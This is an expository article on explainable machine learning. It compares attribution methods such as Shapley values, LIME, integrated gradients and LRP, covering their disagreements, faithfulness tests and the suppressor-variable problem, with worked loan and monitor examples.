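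*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason why two networks that compute the same function should sometimes have different explanations. It uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps it uses and the machinery that carries them out. A list of every calculation that led to a network's output is an explanation, and even a formal proof that the input produces the output, but it is too long to be illuminating. The paper looks for shorter explanations in terms of the features that a network learned. These explanations should differ if the two networks learned different features.

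Even researchers who give up implementation invariance may do so reluctantly. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) introduces a method that attributes predictions to genetic variants using the embedding, the network's learned numerical representation of the variants. Equivalent networks with different embeddings can therefore receive different attributions, which the paper describes as a limitation. However, a variant with no effect on the output still scores zero, so a method can depend on how a network is implemented without making the mistake that Rao and colleagues exposed.

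Another option is to rewrite networks in a standard form before explaining them. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) points out that some violations arise when one linear operation directly follows another, such as normalisation after a convolution. Merging the two operations removes this source of violations. It doesn't help with the three networks that compute the maximum, because they have no such operations to merge.

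The case for invariance is convincing for the applicant. If the bank replaces its network with an equivalent one, every applicant gets the same decision, so the reasons shouldn't change. But an engineer who plans to remove a unit needs an explanation that changes with the network. We can test the applicant's explanation by changing the inputs and the engineer's by changing the units. Different uses can therefore have different rules, but a single list of scores can't follow both.

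The implementation invariance axiom applies only to models that agree on every possible input. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models with equivalent predictions and found that attributions differed greatly between classes of model, such as linear models and trees. Two models can agree on the available data but differ on other inputs, and many attribution methods run models on artificial inputs. A method that satisfies the axiom can therefore give the two models different explanations.

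### What it means for a feature to be absent

So far, we have replaced a missing credit rating with zero. Now suppose again that a missing rating is 0 or 2 with equal chance, independently of the other. The average output is then 2 if we know x1 and 1.5 if we don't. Whichever rating we learn first, x1 adds 0.5 and x2 adds nothing, so the Shapley values change from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0).

The total has fallen from 2 to 0.5 because the comparison is now with an average output of 1.5. The zero for x2 is less obvious. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that interventional Shapley values are averages of the values for each single reference, so we can look at the four possible references separately:

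| Reference | Output at the reference | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The applicant's second rating helps them relative to someone rated (0, 0) and hurts them by the same amount relative to someone rated (0, 2), so the two effects cancel when averaged.

When the ratings are related, there are more ways to fill the gap. Suppose half of past borrowers had ratings of (0, 0) and the other half had (2, 1). For the same applicant, four treatments of a missing rating give four results:

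| How we fill in missing ratings | v(neither) | v(x1) | v(x2) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use zero | 0 | 2 | 1 | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Draw each rating separately | 1.25 | 2 | 1.5 | (0.625, 0.125) |
| Draw them from one past borrower, chosen at random | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Draw from past borrowers who match the known ratings | 1 | 2 | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The second and third rows are both interventional, and the last row is the conditional version. Everyone with a second rating of 1 had a first rating of 2, so each rating can be inferred from the other, and the two get equal credit.

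*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a version of Shapley values that accounts for causes. Setting a feature also changes the features it affects, but not its own causes. In the example, if the first rating influences the second, setting x2 to 1 leaves x1 at 0 or 2 with equal chance, and the result is (0.75, 0.25). If the second influences the first, the result is (0.5, 0.5). The same records fit both causal directions, so the data alone can't determine which is right.

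These calculations reflect the dispute over whether an explanation should be true to the model, as interventional values are, or true to the data, as conditional values are. Causal values describe changes in the world that produced the features. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) counts the conditional and causal versions as attempts to be true to the data. Its method estimates attributions from data and predictions without access to the model, so it can't produce attributions that are true to the model.

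Conditional values tend to credit features that the model never uses, which can be helpful. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index, yet the conditional explanation still gave that feature credit. They point out that this could help an auditor detect whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers removed, though they admit that a simple check of correlations could do the same.

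Many users rely on whichever version of Shapley values their software uses by default. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of tools such as TreeSHAP default to the interventional version. This version suits questions about the model, but not a doctor's questions about a disease.

Another way to choose a version of the Shapley value is by how much it helps people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested this for eight versions that differed only in how they treated absent features. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases such as loan applications and financial transactions, deciding whether each was risky. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate than showing no explanation. Participants found some versions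 clearer than others, and the conditional version raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by about 58%, with no matching gain in accuracy.

The study gives no reason to think one version leads to better decisions, but its estimates of accuracy were too imprecise to rule out modest differences. It also used fast approximations of the Shapley values, which found the correct top feature about 90% of the time for the version with a zero reference but only 63% of the time for the conditional version. Analysts shown conditional explanations were therefore often seeing poor estimates of them.

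The reference can differ between uses, but comparing people requires using the same reference for all of them. The four loan applicants have an average debt of 1.75, so the refused applicant's debt of 3 counts for −2.5 points, and a northern applicant's debt of 1 counts for +1.5. If the bank instead compares each applicant with their own town's average, those figures become −1 and 0. The explanations would then no longer show the 3-point gap between the towns, which came entirely from debt.

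## What experiments show about disagreement and correctness

Examples worked by hand can show why explanations conflict, but not how often people encounter such conflicts. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to find out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewing 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree.

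### Measuring disagreement

All but one of the data scientists said that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these comparisons. We can apply them to the two explanations of the refused loan. The first gave income a score of +12 and debt −6, and the second gave income −3 and debt −4.

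| Measure | What it reports | Loan explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Fraction of the top features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Fraction that also have the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Fraction in both lists with the same sign | ½ |
| Signed rank agreement | Fraction with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | −1 |
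| Pairwise rank agreement | Fraction of pairs placed in the same order | 0 |

Both loan explanations are correct, so low agreement doesn't prove that either one is wrong.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They used models trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants and a large collection of news articles, as well as an image classifier. On the defendant and applicant data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients. But the gradient and SmoothGrad disagreed strongly with the other two. Much of this follows from the definitions, because the gradient and SmoothGrad measure how steeply the model's output changes with each feature, while the other two estimate how much each feature contributes to the output.

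For the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. But this measure is very strict. If one method puts an extra word at the top and otherwise keeps the same order, every other word moves down a place and rank agreement falls to zero, even though the lists share ten of their 11 words.

When LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same large patches of photographs, their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggested that disagreement depends on how finely we divide the image, but the two comparisons also used different methods.

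The later credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) also found partial agreement. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but often ranked features differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.43 between the two methods. Rankings for different models agreed more closely, with an average τ of 0.78, so the choice of explanation method affected the order more than the choice of model did.

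Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, compared five methods on a language model that sorted medical abstracts by type of disease. For each pair of methods, they divided the number of top 20 tokens that the two lists shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.27, which for two lists of 20 different tokens means eight or nine in common. Agreement was lowest, at 0.17, for a vague category of general conditions, where the model recognised only 6% of the abstracts. The researchers concluded that disagreement could warn of an unreliable prediction, but they compared the methods on only one abstract per category, so the evidence is weak.

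High agreement between explanations doesn't prove they are correct either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement as something developers can adjust when they train a model, so two explanations might agree because of the training, whether or not they are right.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7.0% for gradient times input. About a third of their reasons concerned the theory behind a method or how recent its paper was, and another third concerned whether the result matched intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because explanations are most useful when they reveal something unexpected, such as the watermark on the horse photographs.

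Krishna and colleagues reported that 86% of responses involved arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model.

### Deleting and restoring features

The usual way to measure faithfulness is the deletion test. We remove features in the order the explanation ranks them, most important first, and record the model's output. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. The insertion test starts with a blank input and restores the features in the same order, and a good ranking should make the output rise quickly.

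These tests favour some definitions of importance over others. Take x1 + x2 + x3 at (1, 2, −2) again, with zero as the reference. The largest Shapley value belongs to x2, but the smallest sufficient set contains only x1. Here is the first step of three possible tests:

| Test | Result with x2 first | Result with x1 first | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the top feature and look for a low output | −1 | 0 | x2 first |
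| Restore only the top feature and look for a high output | 2 | 1 | x2 first |
| Restore only the top feature and look for low distortion | 0.5 | 0 | x1 first |

A high output can still be far from the original one, so choosing the deletion test already favours contributions over sufficient sets. Occlusion has an even more direct advantage, because its scores are exactly what the test's first step measures. Macdonald and colleagues used a version of the third test in their rate-distortion experiments.

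In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) applied a range of such tests to 14 methods on eight image data sets. A method passes one of these tests, Sensitivity-n, if the scores of any n features add up to the change in output when we remove those features. For max(x1, x2) at (2, 1), with zero as the reference, the test requires scores of (1, 0) for n = 1 and scores that add up to 2 for n = 2. Occlusion passes for n = 1 and the Shapley value passes for n = 2, but no scores can pass both. In practice, researchers remove random sets of features and report how strongly the summed scores correlate with the changes in output.

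Gevaert and colleagues confirmed that tests meant to assess the same thing appear to measure different properties. Some methods did well where others did badly, and results on one data set did not always hold on another. Deep SHAP did not always beat DeepLIFT, which requires less computation. A better theoretical foundation therefore didn't always lead to a better score, though the scores may not have measured the properties the theory is meant to guarantee.

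The choice of replacement for a deleted pixel also affects the result. Using the average value hardly changes a pixel that was already close to average, random noise adds artificial patterns, and blurring may leave some of the information in place. A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) is meant to avoid giving a model unfamiliar inputs. It deletes the top features throughout the data and trains a new model on the altered data.

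Gevaert and colleagues left out ROAR, which removes features and retrains the model, because the retrained model may rely on different features. Suppose a lender's two credit ratings are always equal and the original model uses only the first. An explanation that attributes the model's predictions entirely to the first rating is correct. But a model retrained without that rating can use the second and predict equally well, so the explanation would fail under ROAR.

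Newer benchmarks also find that the best method depends on the test. *DocXEval* (2026) covers models that interpret documents using more than one kind of input, such as text and images. Attention-based methods did best on robustness, while LIME and occlusion were among the best on complexity. KernelSHAP ranked well below every other method on complexity.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found that three common faithfulness measures, including deletion and insertion, poorly predicted how useful explanations were to people in practice. Explanations helped people on two data sets, but on ImageNet no method improved on the baseline.

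### Tests on language models

Deleting words from a sentence can leave text unlike anything the model saw in training. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this matters for seven language models on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then counted how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size, which would happen about half the time with a useless explanation.

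One task was to judge how the meaning of one sentence relates to another. For the Llama-3.2 model, the explanations had these win rates:

| Explanation | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Attention did slightly better than the gradient under deletion and much worse under replacement, which was the largest change in the study. Basu and Chakraborty counted a result above 55% as positive evidence, and the choice between deletion and replacement moved attention across that line in only five of 28 comparisons. They also reported that explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 tests with deletion, but only two of the 18 had win rates below 40%, and several were just under 50%.

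Some tests keep each token with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that this favors methods with larger scores. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, while another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The relative importance is the same, but the test keeps an average of 1.8 tokens for the first method and 0.6 for the second. The paper corrects for this by keeping the same expected amount of text for every method.

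A similar problem arises when researchers want to know which supplied passages a language model relied on to answer a question. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that two common measures tend to favour methods based on leaving out one source at a time. On one data set, Attribot, one such method, scored 0.82 on one of these measures, while TokenShapley scored 0.16. The paper's own measure ranked the methods differently, particularly for two Qwen models.

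*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 mistakes by language models. Altering the tokens that LRP ranked highest fixed every mistake, taking an average of 1.7 tokens with one version of LRP and 2.0 with another. Using the plain gradient to rank tokens failed in some cases. This is good evidence that LRP can find tokens that change a decision, even though the Taylor expansions behind its rules don't hold in general.

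*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested language models' explanations of their own answers on the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The models scored the features and proposed changes that would reverse the answer. ChatGPT-5 and especially Llama-3.1 often proposed changing features they had scored low. Claude-4.6's scores and changes agreed more, but such agreement is weak evidence of correctness if a model uses its own scores to choose the changes.

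Generated text also makes it less clear what an attribution should explain. After a model has written "New", it may continue with "York" mainly because of that word. A high score for "New" is then correct, but it doesn't show what in the user's prompt led to "New York". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading such a score as an explanation of the prompt's influence.

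The same paper found that integrated gradients had a large completeness error on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change suddenly between the reference and the input, which can make the output jump. Integrated gradients adds up slopes, so it misses these jumps. For example, a function that is 0 up to x = 1 and 1 beyond it has a slope of zero on both sides of the jump, so with zero as the reference, integrated gradients would give 0 at x = 2 instead of 1. Holding the choice of sub-networks fixed reduced the error substantially.

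### Randomised weights and known answers

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced another kind of test, which replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. They reasoned that if an explanation doesn't change, it can't be describing what the model learned. The test is useful for catching serious failures, such as the LRP heatmaps that Sixt and colleagues found to be insensitive to the later layers. But even a method that always assigned the whole output to the first pixel would pass, because the output changes with the weights.

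Researchers can also design tests where the right answer is known in advance. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) disconnects parts of an image from the output, so any credit those parts receive is a mistake. Rao and colleagues later used this approach to expose the positive-weight rule. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested attribution methods in artificial settings with known ground truth and found that they still disagreed. Disagreement on real models therefore can't be due only to the difficulty of knowing what those models compute.

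For real photographs or medical scans, the known answer is usually a region marked by a person. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a study of chest X-rays in which all seven explanation methods were significantly worse than radiologists at locating the relevant areas. This is a good reason not to substitute the heatmaps for a radiologist's markings, but it doesn't prove that the heatmaps misrepresent the models, since a model may rely on something outside the marked area.

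Comparing a heatmap with a marked region usually requires a threshold, above which a pixel counts as highlighted. Suppose the region covers the first two of four pixels. One method scores the pixels (1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and another scores them (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1). We can measure the overlap by dividing the number of pixels in both the region and the highlighted area by the number in either. With a threshold of 0.5, the methods get ½ and ⅔. With a threshold of 0.2, they get 1 and ⅔, so their ranking reverses. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) found such reversals in practice, with gradient-based methods benefiting from low thresholds. It recommends averaging over all thresholds.

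### A feature that cancels noise

Haufe and colleagues argue that the deletion test and many explanation methods share a deeper fault. The model x1 − x2, which recovered a signal by subtracting interference, shows the problem. Suppose x1 is now a hospital monitor's reading and x2 measures the disturbance in it. The signal and the disturbance are each 1 or −1 with equal chance and have no connection with each other. With the average input, (0, 0), as the reference, the contributions in the four equally likely cases are:

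| Signal | Reading x1 | Disturbance x2 | Output | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The disturbance is 1 just as often when the signal is 1 as when it is −1, so x2 alone carries no information about the signal. x2 is a suppressor variable, a feature that helps a model by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Yet x2 receives a nonzero score in every row and all the credit in the second row. Interventional Shapley values, integrated gradients and LRP-0 give identical scores here because the model is linear. With absent features set to zero, the smallest sufficient set for the second row is also x2 alone.

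The deletion test doesn't reveal the problem. If we replace x2 with its average of zero, the output is just x1. In half the cases x1 is zero, and we can't tell whether the signal is 1 or −1. The model gets worse, so the test counts x2 as important.

Haufe and colleagues propose a formal requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives significant nonzero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the quantity the model is meant to predict. They list gradients, LIME, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients and Shapley values among the methods that can violate it, though for Shapley values the result may depend on the value function.

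An alternative called Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the output of a linear model. Across the four cases, this covariance is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so only x1 receives credit. Newer versions extend Pattern to nonlinear models.

Several benchmarks test methods on data with known suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods performed poorly even on linear problems. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems, using images of shapes made of four squares against different kinds of background noise. *EXACT* (2024) collects such data sets in a prototype platform where researchers can test their own methods. Haufe and colleagues describe further benchmarks, some made from text with balanced numbers of men and women and others from brain scans with artificial lesions. They accept that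 no artificial data set covers every realistic situation, so a good result is only partial evidence for a method.

### Right about the model, wrong about the world

A defender of the methods can reply that they describe the model accurately, even if they don't describe the data. Gevaert and colleagues evaluate attributions only as descriptions of a model, and by that standard the scores for x2 are justified. If the device that measures the disturbance failed and always returned zero, the model would stop working in half the cases. An engineer maintaining the monitor needs to know this, and an explanation that gave x2 a score of zero would hide it.

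Haufe and colleagues concede that most methods try to find the features a model uses, and that a developer could use the results to remove unnecessary inputs. They object to the conclusions people draw from the scores these methods give each feature. Suppose an aptitude test understates the ability of one group of job applicants, and a hiring model adds points to correct for it. Group membership then receives a nonzero score, which an auditor could mistake for discrimination. The score is accurate, but to understand what the model is doing with that feature, the auditor also needs to know how the data arose.

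Even the claim that the monitor's model uses x2 depends on which intervention is meant. If the disturbance changes in the hospital, x1 and x2 change together and the output stays the same. The output changes only if x2 changes while x1 stays fixed, as when a device fails.

Once researchers have stated what a method should find, experiments can show that it fails. The scores for x2 are not good evidence about the signal, but a score of zero would mislead anyone trying to learn which devices the model needs. More data could make either result more certain, but the hospital would still have to decide whether it wanted to learn about its patients or its software.
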